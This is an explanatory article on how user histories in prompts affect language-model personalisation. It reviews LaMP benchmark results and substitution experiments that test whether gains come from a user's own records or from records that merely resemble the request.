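# How a user's history steers a language model's output, and whether past responses matter more than past inputs

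## What is a personalisation history and how does it reach the model?

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces a likely continuation. Two people who send the same prompt to the same model get much the same answer, apart from some randomness in how the program picks its words. That is fine for a question about the boiling point of ethanol, but less so for a headline, since two journalists would want different headlines on the same article. Personalisation means making the output depend on who asks as well as on what they ask. It usually draws on records of what the person did before, such as the titles they gave their papers, the tags they put on films or the scores they gave products. These records form a personalisation history, though many papers use the term "user profile".

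Researchers have had good evidence since 2023 that adding a user's history to the prompt improves results on a range of tasks. They know less about which part of the history causes the improvement. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of User Profile*, concluded that the user's past responses matter more than the inputs they responded to. How far that holds depends a good deal on what the history contains and how the system feeds it to the model.

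### One set of weights for everybody

Training fixes a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an output. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani, 2024) lists ways to personalise such a model: retrain some or all of the weights for each user, attach a learned numerical representation of the user, or put the user's material in the prompt. Retraining and attached representations need a lot of storage and computation, and they work badly for a user with little history. A model retrained on someone's private text may also memorise it. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) adds that a service retraining a model for each of its millions of users would have to store and run all of those models separately.

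Putting text in the prompt avoids all this and works with any off-the-shelf model. Every user shares the same weights, and only the prompt differs. If the records are left out of the next prompt, the model goes back to its generic answer.

In some experiments the model is frozen, meaning that the researchers use it as its developer released it. In others, they first fine-tune a small model on the task, with training examples from thousands of users, and then test it with histories in the prompt. Every user still gets the same weights. But the fine-tuned model has been trained to use a history for that particular task and the frozen one has not, so the two may respond to a history differently.

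### Records and notation

A record is normally a pair (x_i, y_i). The past input x_i is whatever the user was responding to, such as an article that needed a headline. The past response y_i is what came of it, in this case the headline. The history of user u is the set of that user's records:

P_u = {(x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), …, (x_n, y_n)}

When the user sends a new input x, the model produces a response y. Without a history, the model assigns each possible response a probability p(y | x), the probability of y given x. With the user's history P_u, this becomes p(y | x, P_u). The history's effect is the difference between these two probabilities. The effect is good if the history makes the response this user would have given more probable.

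*Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses slightly different words for the same structure. Each record has a "historical context", a "user action" and optional extras such as the date. "User action" is a useful term because it makes clear that y_i is something the user did when faced with x_i.

### Query, retrieve, build the prompt

Histories are often too long to include in full. In LaMP, the source of most of this evidence, the average journalist has about 205 past articles, while the small model in the original experiments accepted only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input. Current models accept far more, but each extra token still costs money and slows the response. Systems therefore pick a few records for each request. Salemi, Mysore and their co-authors set out the standard three-step procedure.

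First, a function φ_q turns the current input x into a search query. In LaMP the query is just the input itself.

Next, a retriever R compares the query with the records in P_u and returns the k best matches. It usually ranks records by semantic similarity, meaning how close each one is to the query in topic or wording, but it can also take the most recent records or pick some at random. A retriever called BM25 measures similarity by counting shared words and giving rare words more weight. Another, Contriever, uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, so it can match texts that have few words in common. In *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (2023), a study aimed at voice assistants, Contriever added roughly 10 to 30 seconds per request and did not significantly beat BM25 on many of the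 tasks.

Finally, a function φ_p combines the retrieved records and the current input into one prompt. Written out in full, the model receives

x̄ = φ_p(x, R(φ_q(x), P_u, k))

in place of x alone.

In the last step, Salemi and colleagues worked within a 512-token limit. They reserved 256 tokens for the request and divided the rest equally among the records, so four records would get 64 tokens each. When a record was too long, they cut the article, abstract or review and kept the title, tag or score, on the grounds that the text they cut mattered less to performance. The standard pipeline was therefore already shortening past inputs to preserve past responses a year before Wu and colleagues compared the two.

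### A headline with and without history

Take an invented newspaper columnist who wants a headline. With no history, the prompt contains the instruction and the article:

> Generate a headline for the following article: The transit agency will end late-night buses on six routes in January, because too few passengers ride after eleven to cover the drivers' wages.

A model might well answer "Transit Agency to End Late-Night Bus Service on Six Routes". It is accurate, and anybody could have written it.

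Now suppose the retriever searches the columnist's past work and returns two records, both about cuts to local services. In LaMP's wording the prompt becomes:

> "Who Gets Mill Street on a Saturday?" is the title for "The council voted on Tuesday to close Mill Street to cars at weekends, after a summer trial that split shopkeepers and cyclists", and "Who Will Teach Our Kids to Swim?" is the title for "The county's last public pool will shut in October unless officials find the money to repair its roof". Generate a headline for the following article: The transit agency will end late-night buses on six routes in January, because too few passengers ride after eleven to cover the drivers' wages.

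A plausible answer this time is "Who Drives the Night Shift Home?"

Several things in the longer prompt could have produced the change, and one example cannot separate their effects. The two past articles show that the columnist covers local services, though the request had already made that fairly plain. The two past headlines show that she habitually asks a question, starts it with "Who" and leaves out the institution. The pairing, meaning the correct match between each article and its own headline, hints that she gets from one to the other by asking who stands to lose. Any two decent headlines, from any journalist, would also have prompted the model to write a short headline with capitals.

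To measure the effect of a history, researchers need to compare prompts that differ only in that history. Liu and colleagues label the context and the action in each record separately. They keep the surrounding instructions and markers in place even when the history is empty, so any difference in the output comes from the records.

### LaMP and its six public tasks

Salemi and colleagues released LaMP (Language Model Personalization) in April 2023. It has seven tasks, but most researchers skip the sixth, writing email subject lines, because it depends on a licensed collection of private email. The other six remain standard. For example, *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) uses all six with the original metrics.

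| Task | Past input, and its writer | Past response, and its writer | Mean records per user | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMP-1, citations | Abstract of an earlier paper, by the user and any co-authors | Title of that paper, by the same people | 84 | Accuracy |
| LaMP-2, film tags | Description of a film, from an online film database | One of 15 tags, chosen by the user | 87 | Accuracy, F1 |
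| LaMP-3, product ratings | Product review, by the user | Score from 1 to 5, given by the user | 185 | MAE, RMSE |
| LaMP-4, headlines | Article text, by the journalist | Headline, credited to the journalist | 205 | ROUGE |
| LaMP-5, paper titles | Abstract, by the user and any co-authors | Title, by the same people | 88 | ROUGE |
| LaMP-7, tweets | None | Tweet, by the user | 16 | ROUGE |

In four of the tasks, the model must choose a tag, give a score, write a headline or write a title, as the user did in the records. In the citation and tweet tasks, the records match the task less closely. LaMP-1 asks the model to guess which of two papers an author cited, but the records contain only the author's own titles and abstracts, with no earlier citation choices. In LaMP-7, the records contain only tweets, without matching inputs. For each test item, the benchmark's creators had ChatGPT paraphrase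 one of the user's real tweets, then asked the model under test to rewrite the paraphrase as the user would, with the original tweet as the correct answer. Because of these gaps, Wu and colleagues could compare inputs and responses only on LaMP-2, 3, 4 and 5.

Other features of the data limit what one can conclude from it. The "articles" in LaMP-4 average about 30 words, so they are closer to blurbs. The users are unusually prolific, since an author needs at least 50 papers to be included and a reviewer at least 100 reviews. Most of the text was public on the web before 2023, so some of the answers may have been in a model's training data.

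LaMP also offers two ways of splitting its data. The user-based split puts different people in the training and test data, to test how well a system handles new users. The time-based split uses a person's older records as the history and the newer ones as the test, which is closer to how an assistant would be used by a returning user.

### How the scores work

Accuracy is the share of answers that are exactly right. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is how often the model was right when it used a tag, and recall is how often it used a tag when that tag was right. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance, in stars, between the predicted score and the real one, so lower is better. Root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the errors before averaging, so large errors count more. ROUGE measures how much a generated text overlaps with what the user wrote. ROUGE-1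 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Suppose the columnist published "Who Takes the Last Bus Home?" The headline written with her history shares three of its six words with that one, so its ROUGE-1 score is 0.50. The generic headline shares only "bus" and scores about 0.12. A third headline could delight her and still score zero if it shared no words with the published one. Salemi and colleagues concede that such metrics don't account for the user's own judgement.

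They ran FlanT5-XXL, a frozen model with 11 billion parameters, with and without histories on the user-based split. With histories, citation accuracy rose from 0.520, barely above chance, to 0.699. Tagging accuracy rose from 0.365 to 0.414, and the error in ratings fell from 0.344 to 0.267 stars. ROUGE-1 rose from 0.163 to 0.182 for headlines but fell slightly for tweets, from 0.453 to 0.448. Whether a history helps can also depend on the metric. With GPT-3.5, adding a history lowered the MAE on ratings from 0.706 to 0.620 but raised the RMSE from 0.972 to 1.049, which suggests that typical errors shrank while large errors grew.

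Scores for headline generation have hardly changed since 2023. On the time-based split, FlanT5-XXL reached 0.188 with a history that year, and the best result Liu and colleagues report for Qwen3.5-9B, a far more recent model, is 0.199. An article can have many good headlines, but the metric compares the output with only one, so even a real improvement should raise the score by only about 0.01 or 0.02.

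### Who wrote the past response?

Salemi, Mysore and their co-authors define a history as past inputs together with outputs "produced by or approved by the user", and Wu and colleagues repeat the phrase. The 2024 paper on retrieval by Salemi and colleagues uses "written or edited by the user" instead. These definitions cover quite different situations.

The user may have written the response, by typing the headline or picking the score, which makes it direct evidence of what the user does. If an assistant wrote it and the user approved it, for example by sending the drafted email or by editing the draft and keeping it, the evidence is weaker, since people accept many sentences they would never have written. A chat reply that an assistant wrote and nobody reviewed is mostly evidence of the model's own habits, since the user may have liked it, ignored it or copied half of it.

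People produced all the responses in LaMP (titles, tags, scores and tweets), and none is a model's draft that a user approved. The user credited with a response may not have written it alone, or at all, because papers have co-authors, LaMP credits a jointly written article to its first author, and in many newsrooms an editor writes the headline. A LaMP result about "responses produced or approved by users" therefore covers only responses users produced. Separate evidence is needed to show whether it extends to approved drafts or to an assistant's old replies.

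### What current assistants keep

That gap matters because commercial assistants' histories consist largely of conversations. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. It does not retain every detail or search the history for every reply. The newer version of the feature maintains a running summary of the user, while the older one keeps a list of separate items. The history reaches the model by the familiar route, as OpenAI says relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones".

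Claude works similarly. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, it saves notes by topic during the conversation, about things like the user's role, projects, colleagues and preferred communication style. It leaves out health, religion, politics and other sensitive subjects unless the user opts in. Users on paid plans can also have it search their old chats.

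A summary or set of notes like this is a memory profile. A LaMP history keeps the columnist's headlines word for word, while a memory profile might reduce them to "likes headlines that ask a question" and lose the examples. Neither company describes storing inputs paired with their responses. A search through old chats can recover original wording, but the assistant wrote much of the text in those chats.

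### Retrieval of facts and learning from examples

Anthropic calls its chat search retrieval-augmented generation, which is the general technique of fetching documents and adding them to the prompt. It is usually used to supply facts. If someone asks when the late buses stop, a system can fetch the agency's notice, which contains the answer. Any document with the right date would work, no matter whose it was. A columnist's old headlines don't contain her next one, so if they help a model write it, they must do so in some way other than supplying the answer.

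One such way is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from worked examples in the prompt with no change to its weights. For instance, a model given three film descriptions with their tags will tag a fourth in the same format. As Wu and colleagues point out, the examples must be complete pairs of input and output, because the model is supposed to infer how one leads to the other. The pairs don't have to come from any particular person.

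A personalisation history reaches the model through the same kind of retriever that supplies factual documents, and it is often laid out like a set of worked examples. A better score with a history therefore does not by itself show that the model has inferred anything about the user. The records may have helped because they covered a similar subject or, as Liu and colleagues note, because they were good examples of the task that would have worked for any user. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment has to vary whose records go into the prompt independently of how closely those records resemble the request.

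## Does history help because it is the user's own or because it resembles the request?

A record that a retriever picks from a user's history both belongs to the user and resembles the request. To separate these two properties, Wu and colleagues picked records in four ways, so that each property could be present without the other, and compared each result with that of a prompt that had no history.

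| | Picked at random | Picked by similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| **From anyone** | A random record from all users' pooled histories | The closest record in a random sample of that pool |
| **From the user** | A random record from the user's history | The closest record in the user's history |

The sample in the top right cell makes the comparison fairer by roughly equalizing the number of records searched. A retriever that could search every stranger's papers would have hundreds of thousands of possible matches, against about 90 in one author's history. Wu and colleagues therefore drew a random subset, P_sub, from the pooled records, with as many records as the average user has, and let the retriever search only that. The subset has about 91 records for citations, 159 for film tags, 188 for ratings, 287 for headlines, 90 for paper titles and only 18 for tweets. In the earlier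 notation, the two similarity arms are R(φ_q(x), P_sub, k) and R(φ_q(x), P_u, k).

The main experiment fine-tunes Flan-T5-base, a model with 250 million parameters, on the tasks. It was repeated with a frozen model, the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In the main comparison, the model gets one past record (k = 1). The experiment uses LaMP's user-based split, so the model could not have learned the evaluated users' habits in training. All scores come from the validation set because the test set was unavailable.

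### Results by task

With Flan-T5, similar records from strangers improved film tags and paper titles, but made the output worse than no history on the other four tasks (citations, ratings, headlines and tweets). A random record from the user's own history did better than a stranger's similar one on most tasks. The user's record most similar to the request did best, with gains on almost every task. Wu and colleagues concluded that a history helps mainly because it is the user's, and that similarity helps only when the records are also the user's own. The second claim is too strong, since similar records from strangers improved film tags and paper titles.

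The effect sizes below come from Salemi and colleagues, who had already run three of the four arms with the same model, the same validation data and one record per prompt. They did not test similar records from strangers, so the last column gives only the direction that Wu and colleagues found.

| Task and metric | No history | Random, anyone's | Random, own | Closest own (BM25) | Closest own (Contriever) | Closest, strangers' |
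|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMP-1, citations (accuracy) | 0.522 | 0.526 | 0.597 | 0.623 | 0.695 | Hurt |
| LaMP-2, film tags (accuracy) | 0.449 | 0.447 | 0.513 | 0.498 | 0.524 | Helped |
| LaMP-3, ratings (MAE, lower is better) | 0.314 | 0.324 | 0.312 | 0.282 | 0.275 | Hurt |
| LaMP-4, headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.158 | 0.163 | 0.167 | 0.176 | 0.188 | Hurt |
| LaMP-5, paper titles (ROUGE-1) | 0.424 | 0.387 | 0.389 | 0.441 | 0.405 | Helped |
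| LaMP-7, tweets (ROUGE-1) | 0.511 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.520 | 0.522 | Hurt |

Replacing a random record from any user with a random one of the user's own helps a lot on two tasks, adding 7.1 points for citations and 6.6 for film tags. The gain is only 0.012 stars for ratings, 0.004 for headlines and 0.002 for titles, and there is none for tweets. On those four tasks, it matters more to choose the user's record that is most similar to the request instead of a random one. The effect is strongest for titles. A random paper lowers the score from 0.424 to below 0.39 whether or not the same author wrote it, while the author's paper that BM25 ranks as most similar raises it to 0.441. These figures therefore don't show that ownership generally matters more than similarity.

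Some of the differences are too small to interpret. The film-tag validation set has 692 items, so an accuracy near 0.5 has a standard error of about 1.9 points. On that set, the record BM25 chose gave lower accuracy than a random record from the user's own history (0.498 against 0.513), but Salemi and colleagues found the reverse on the test set (0.524 against 0.497). The advantage of a random record from the user's own history over one from anyone's is more reliable, at 6.6 points on the validation set and 5.5 on the test set.

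With the frozen Llama 2, the user's own records improved most tasks, whether chosen at random or for their similarity to the request, but by less than with the fine-tuned model. Strangers' records helped only with citations and titles, and titles were the only task where they helped both models.

On the tweet task, even the user's own records did not help Llama 2. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model without fine-tuning struggles to pick up preferences from the prompt. GPT-3.5, also not fine-tuned, fell from 0.399 to 0.390 on the same task when given the user's history in the original LaMP experiments. The task itself may partly explain these results, because a model can score well by barely changing the paraphrased tweet, and a history that encourages freer rewriting can easily lower the score.

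### A random record is not a random topic

Comparing the two random arms does not cleanly test ownership, even though neither involves a retriever, because random documents from a user's history still reflect the user's topics. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) identifies this flaw in such comparisons.

Suppose a computer scientist has written 90 papers, most of them about wireless sensor networks, and wants a language model to write a title for her next one. A random paper from her history is probably about sensor networks, while a random paper from all users' histories could be about compilers or medical images. Hers will probably help the model more, but a sensor-network paper by another author might help just as much.

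A clean test of ownership would change whose record is chosen while keeping its closeness to the request fixed. In the two-by-two design, switching from anyone's records to the user's own tends to raise closeness too, whether the records are random or retrieved. Random records from the user tend to be closer because people specialise. Retrieved ones tend to be closer even when the number of candidates is matched. If a user writes mostly about sensor networks, the best match among 90 of their papers will usually be closer to the request than the best match among 90 papers about everything. For tweets, the closest of 18 tweets from random strangers may hardly resemble the request at all. The arm meant to isolate similarity may therefore have used records with little similarity to the request, which would be enough to explain some of its failures.

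The comparison that best supports Wu and colleagues is between a random record from the user's own history and the strangers' record closest to the request. The user's own record did better on most tasks. If the stranger's record was more similar to the request in those cases, ownership must have more than made up for the difference. It seems plausible that the stranger's record was more similar for product ratings, since one person's purchases range widely, but less plausible for a specialist author. Wu and colleagues do not report how similar the records in each arm were to the request, so this remains uncertain.

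Ownership has its largest effect in the table on citations, but that result is one of the hardest to interpret as evidence about personal habits. The records in an author's history don't include her citation choices, so a random record can help mainly by showing which field she works in. Knowing her field is useful because Salemi and colleagues used as the wrong option a paper that one of her co-authors cited and she did not, which tends to come from a neighbouring subject. Their description of the dataset also doesn't mention removing self-citations. If she cited her own earlier work, the right answer may be in her history, where a retriever can find it.

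The topic an author works on is a fact about her, and it may be the most useful one for predicting her citations. Someone who only wants better output need not care whether the improvement comes from the author's interests or her habits. But if it comes from the topic, a public example on the same subject could replace her private record, and the system would not need to store her history. The design cannot settle this because it doesn't measure the user-specific effect, the part of the benefit that would disappear if a comparable record from another person replaced hers. Measuring it requires matched substitution, which later studies carried out.

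Comparisons that don't match users' histories by topic are still common. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression*, had a frozen model of about 7 billion parameters sort news articles into 15 categories. It was right 64.5% of the time with no history, 66.5% with a random other user's profile, and about 75% with a summary of the user's own history. The prompts were the same length, which ruled out extra text as the explanation, and the researchers credited the gain to having the right user's history. But a politics reporter and a food writer file their articles under different categories, so a random user's profile also has the wrong topics, and that could account for the gain.

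This objection applies less to their result on product ratings, where the random user's profile also did significantly worse than the user's own (p = 0.016). A product's type predicts its score much less well than an article's subject predicts its category, since a harsh reviewer can give low scores to very different products.

### What ROUGE can show about style

The metric is also a problem for headlines, titles and tweets, because ROUGE scores a shared topic word the same as a shared turn of phrase.

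Suppose the computer scientist called her paper "Night Shift: Letting Wireless Sensor Networks Sleep". The flat title "Sleep Scheduling for Wireless Sensor Networks" shares four words with it and gets a ROUGE-1 score of about 0.62. "Early to Bed: Saving Power in Remote Monitors" is much closer to her style, with a joke before the colon and a plain description after it, but it scores zero because it shares no words with her title. The four words behind the 0.62 could have come from anyone's paper on sensor networks.

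The choice of retriever can add to this effect. BM25 retrieves records that share words with the request, and ROUGE scores the output by the words it shares with the reference answer. On the title task, replacing Contriever with BM25 on the same authors' histories raised the score by 0.036 on the validation set and 0.009 on the test set. Using a random record from another author instead of one from the author's own history changed the score by 0.002 and 0.001, respectively.

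Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, object that ROUGE and similar metrics measure overlap in content and overlook style. To get at style they held the content fixed. They summarised a text that a real person had written, gave a model the summary with five other samples of that person's writing, and asked for a new text in the same style. They then used several tests of authorship:

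- One classifier guessed which author had written the output.
- Another judged whether the output and the original came from the same person.
- A statistical profile of each author measured how far the output was from that author's usual word choice and sentence structure.
- A commercial detector estimated whether a machine had written it.

The study covered about 400 authors and models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The models partly matched people's styles in news and email but did poorly with blogs and forum posts, and more samples helped little. A classifier trained on someone's emails can learn what that person writes about as well as how, so it may attribute an output to them just because the subject is right. Wang and colleagues also ran four of the models with only the summary, which provides a partial check because the summary gives the topic without the samples.

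ROUGE still has some use for measuring style, though. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether each metric, given a reference text by some author and two candidates, scored the stylistically closer candidate higher. Guessing would be right half the time.

| The two candidates | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Texts from different kinds of writing, such as an email and a short story | 85.8% | 85.4% |
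| Texts of the same kind by different authors | 69.5% | 67.3% |
| Two model outputs for the same request, one written with a sample of the author's work and one without | 61.3% | 63.1% |

The last row is the closest to personalisation because the two candidates share a topic, and ROUGE does only slightly better than chance there. GPT-4.1 as a judge reached 67.8%, which was not significantly better than ROUGE-L. Part of the difficulty may come from the outputs, since a model given a writing sample doesn't necessarily adopt its style. Jangra and colleagues got better results by combining different kinds of metrics, which they recommend.

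They also found that word-overlap metrics did worse when the reference texts were short. Most of their references ran to hundreds of words, while the headlines and titles in LaMP average just under ten. Habits such as writing long sentences or using many semicolons can show up in a page of prose, but a title is too short to show them. The weak signal they found in long texts therefore gives little reason to treat a LaMP score as a measure of style.

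Human judges are not an easy substitute. In a small annotation study by the same team, annotators agreed about content 78% of the time and about style only 64%. The survey *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (2025) goes further, saying that only the target user can accurately judge whether a text suits them. It also describes a newer metric, ExPerT, that breaks the output and the reference into small claims and scores them for content and writing style. Wu and colleagues had only ROUGE for these three tasks. A higher ROUGE score means the wording is closer to what the user published, which could reflect the user's style or just their vocabulary.

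Film tags avoid this problem because each tag is scored as right or wrong, so shared topic words don't raise the score. A user's films are also likely to vary more than a specialist's papers. For both reasons, the gain of about six points from a random record in the user's own history is the best evidence in these early experiments that history helps because it is the user's own. A random record may still resemble the request, though, if the user favours genres that go with certain tags.

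### From Flan-T5 to later models

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that they fine-tuned only models of up to 1 billion parameters and tested frozen models only up to 7 billion. In 2026, Liu and colleagues ran the same six tasks on Qwen3.5-9B, which is about 36 times the size of Flan-T5-base. A larger model might infer more about a user from one record, but it might also gain less from that record because it can already write a competent title with less help from an example.

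The frozen Qwen3.5-9B answers 64.5% of the citation questions correctly when Contriever chooses the records. The smaller, fine-tuned Flan-T5-base reached 68.8% in 2023 with a single record, so training on the task seems to matter a good deal here. It is therefore risky to assume that a result from a small fine-tuned model holds for a large frozen one, or vice versa.

Romanova and colleagues tested this on a newer model, Qwen2.5-3B. They kept the model frozen and trained an add-on that compresses six past records into eight lists of numbers, which the model receives in place of the text. On four tasks, the model performed almost the same with a random stranger's history as with the user's own. Citation accuracy was 0.6707 with the user's own history and 0.6700 with the stranger's, and ROUGE-1 for paper titles was 0.5008 and 0.5006. Results for headlines (0.1923 and 0.1859) and ratings (errors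 of 0.436 and 0.446 stars) were slightly better with the user's own history, but the differences were no larger than the variation between training runs.

Removing the history altogether also hardly changed these scores, so the compression may have lost whatever was useful in the records. The lack of a gap is therefore only weak evidence that ownership doesn't matter. Still, the clear advantage that Flan-T5 got from an author's own papers on the citation task did not reappear.

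## How much of the benefit disappears when another person's records are substituted?

A substitution test replaces a user's records in the prompt with another person's and measures how much worse the model does. Liu and colleagues chose replacements that closely resembled the originals so that a change of topic would not inflate the drop. About 59% of the history's benefit remained, so about 41% was specific to the user. Several details of the test make the 41% figure less certain than it looks.

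### How a matched swap works

Take again the computer scientist who writes about wireless sensor networks and wants a title for a new abstract. Suppose her history includes an abstract about switching sensors off to save power, titled "Let Sleeping Nodes Lie". A random swap might replace this record with a paper on compilers. A matched swap replaces it with another author's abstract on saving power in sensors, of similar length and date, which might be titled "An Energy-Efficient Duty-Cycling Protocol". The model still gets an example on the right subject, but the example no longer shows how she writes titles.

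Liu and colleagues built swaps like this for the six public LaMP tasks:

1. They used the time-based split and allowed only records dated before the item to be predicted. They also removed the item itself, exact copies and near-duplicates. A copy of the answer in the user's history would have given her own records an advantage that no stranger's could match.
2. Contriever fetched up to 20 records from the history. A small trained model, the controller, then picked up to ten of them one at a time, with the option to stop early or pick none.
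3. For each candidate record, they looked for three replacements by other users in the same task. A replacement had to be similar in the content of its past input, its relevance to the current request, its length and, where available, its date. The matching program could not see the past responses. Differences between users should show up in the responses, so matching on them would have removed part of the effect.
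4. They put the records into the prompt of a frozen Qwen3.5-9B and measured how much probability the model assigned to the user's real response.

The last step needs no generated text. For a list of records S, the score is the average log-probability per token of the real response:

ℓ(S) = (1/|y|) Σ_r log p(y_r | y_<r, x, S)

Here x is the current request, y is the response the user really gave, |y| is its length in tokens, and y_<r is the part of it that comes before token r. The gain over no history is then

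g(S) = ℓ(S) − ℓ(∅)

where ∅ is the empty history. A positive gain means that the records made the real response more probable.

This measure is more sensitive than ROUGE. If a history makes the columnist's real headline twice as probable, the gain goes up even if the model would still write a different headline. But like ROUGE, it treats the published response as the only right answer.

### What survived the swap

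| Records in the prompt | Gain per token | Share of the own-history gain | Quality index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | +0.041 | 100% | 100.0 |
| Matched, from another user | +0.024 | 59% | 99.1 |
| Random, from another user | +0.012 | 29% | 98.5 |
| Whole history swapped | +0.005 | 12% | 98.0 |

The user-specific share is the part of the gain that a matched swap removes:

(0.041 − 0.024) / 0.041 = 0.017 / 0.041 ≈ 41%

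A random swap would have put the user-specific share at 71%, about 30 percentage points too high. The excess arises because a randomly chosen record is also less similar to the original, mainly in topic.

Gains of a few hundredths per token add up over a response. For a headline of 12 tokens, a gain of 0.041 per token makes the headline e^(12 × 0.041) ≈ 1.64 times as probable as without a history. With matched records from someone else, the factor is 1.33, and with the whole history swapped, it is 1.06. These factors are only illustrations, since the published gains are averages over all six tasks and the gain for headlines alone may differ.

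The quality index averages the tasks' ordinary metrics, such as accuracy and ROUGE, after putting them on a common scale where the user's own records score 100. The matched swap lowers the score by only 0.9 points, but most of the 100 comes from what the model can do without any history. In a separate test, with the index scaled differently, the score was 96.15 with no history and 98.71 with five retrieved records. A history may therefore add only a few points in total, and 0.9 could be a sizeable part of that. The exact share is unknown because the swap results don't include a score for an empty history.

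### How firm is the 41%?

Liu and colleagues publish no confidence intervals for these gains. Rounding is a minor problem compared with the design of the test, since the unrounded figures would still put the surviving share between 57% and 60%.

It is unclear how many records each matched swap replaced. The same paper trains its controller with a score for how user-specific each record is, and that score swaps one record at a time. For the record in position r, it is

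ρ_r = [ℓ(S) − ℓ(S₋r)]₊ − (1/3) Σ_k [ℓ(S₋r + m_k) − ℓ(S₋r)]₊

where S₋r is the history without that record, m_k is one of its three matched replacements, and the plus sign turns negative values into zero. The score is high when the user's record helps more than the replacements do. The description of the substitution test also speaks of replacing "a target-user record", in the singular.

If the matched swap did replace just one record, the user's other records were still in the prompt and contributed some of the 59% of the gain that remained. The user-specific share of the whole history's benefit would then probably be higher than 41%. The whole-history swap removes 88% of the gain, but it doesn't establish that share because its replacements were not well matched. They differed from the originals by an average of 0.191 standard deviations on the matching variables, compared with 0.041 for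 the matched swap.

The choice of records probably increases the measured loss. The controller learned to prefer records with a high ρ_r, so the histories in the test already favoured records for which ownership seemed to matter. If an ordinary retriever had picked the records, substituting another person's might have removed less of the benefit.

Liu and colleagues compared only the 87.5% of selected records that had three acceptable replacements. The excluded records may well be the unusual ones, such as a paper on a subject that nobody else in the data studies, and these could be especially informative about their owner. Tweet records pose a different problem because they have no past input whose topic the program could match.

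The hardest result to explain comes from a control called owner permutation, meant to check whether the matching procedure could produce a false ownership effect. It reassigns the records' owner labels but keeps their contents. This should not have changed the prompt or the gain, because the prompt contains only the task, the past input, the past response and details such as the date, with no field for the owner. Yet the gain fell from 0.041 to 0.011.

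The new labels presumably changed which records the system looked up. If so, the control was another swap, and a fairly well-matched one, with an average difference of 0.044 standard deviations. Two swaps with almost the same balance then gave gains of 0.024 and 0.011. That 0.013 gap is not much smaller than the 0.017 counted as user-specific, so unless it can be explained, the 41% needs a wide margin of error.

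Liu and colleagues say that the test measures how a frozen model reacts to replacement records and does not identify a causal effect of who the user is. Even if two people's records matched perfectly on topic, length and date, the people would still differ in other ways, such as their profession or the publication they write for. For example, a model that picks up a newspaper's house style from a journalist's old headlines would show a user-specific effect in this test, although any colleague's headlines might have worked as well.

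### Closer matches on news articles

Romanova and colleagues varied how close the match was on a single task, sorting news articles into 15 categories. The task was the original version of LaMP-2, before film tags replaced it. Each history had six past articles, and they swapped all six at once.

In one version, a frozen Qwen2.5-3B received the histories as text. It sorted 66.2% of articles correctly with the user's own history, 63.9% with a similar user's, 60.7% with no history and 58.3% with a random user's. The similar user's history kept 58% of the gain from the user's own, almost exactly the share in the test on six tasks. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the two tests differ in task, model and matching method, and the gap between the user's own history and the similar user's is 2.3 points, or about 37 of the 1,605 test articles.

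Using a random user's history gave worse results than using no history, so in this case the swap adds misleading evidence as well as removing useful evidence.

The main experiment used the paper's compression add-on, this time trained on the news task. It also used artificial histories made up of articles by several other users, chosen so that the set as a whole resembled the original history. In the closest version, each replacement article also had the same category as the one it replaced.

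The measured gain from a history also depends on the no-history baseline. One baseline, a model trained with histories but tested without them, reaches 74.5% accuracy. The other, a separate model trained and tested without histories, reaches 77.1%. The table shows how much of the gain over each baseline remains with each replacement, calculated from the published averages.

| History given to the model | Accuracy | Share of gain kept, history hidden at test time | Share of gain kept, separate model without history |
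|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed from other users, same categories | 78.4% | 81% | 59% |
| Mixed from other users, closest text | 78.2% | 76% | 48% |
| Most similar other user | 75.8% | 26% | None |
| Random other user | 69.2% | None | None |

One could report that a good substitute keeps 81% of the benefit or none of it, depending on the substitute and the baseline chosen. Hiding the history from a model trained with histories makes the history look more valuable, because the model has not learned to work without it. The user's own history adds 4.8 points over that baseline but only 2.3 over a model trained without histories. Romanova and colleagues warn against reading any of these comparisons as the share of the benefit caused by the user's identity.

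Most of the loss from swapping in a random user's history on this task comes from the categories. When the model received only the six category labels, without the articles, the user's own labels outperformed a random user's by 8.7 points, which is 86% of the 10.1-point gap with full histories. When the replacements matched in both category and text, the user's own history led by only 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.8.

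Even this small lead may depend on the add-on having been trained on the same users. Romanova and colleagues trained it on half of the users and tested it on both halves. For users in the training half, their own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points. For new users, the lead was 0.65 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 2.2. An add-on trained on a person's history may learn to identify that history and reproduce what the person usually does, which a stranger's records cannot trigger. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting their data by user.

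A smaller experiment on film tags bears on the best early evidence for ownership, which is the gain of about six points from using a random record from the user's own history. With new users and a single training run, accuracy was 50.0% with the user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's and 49.6% with a random user's. Hiding the history lowered it to 45.1%. Substituting a random user's history therefore kept almost all of the benefit. Some of that benefit may only reflect the model handling a missing history poorly, which the experiment could not check without a separately trained baseline. The test was also too small to rule out a real difference of a couple of points between the histories.

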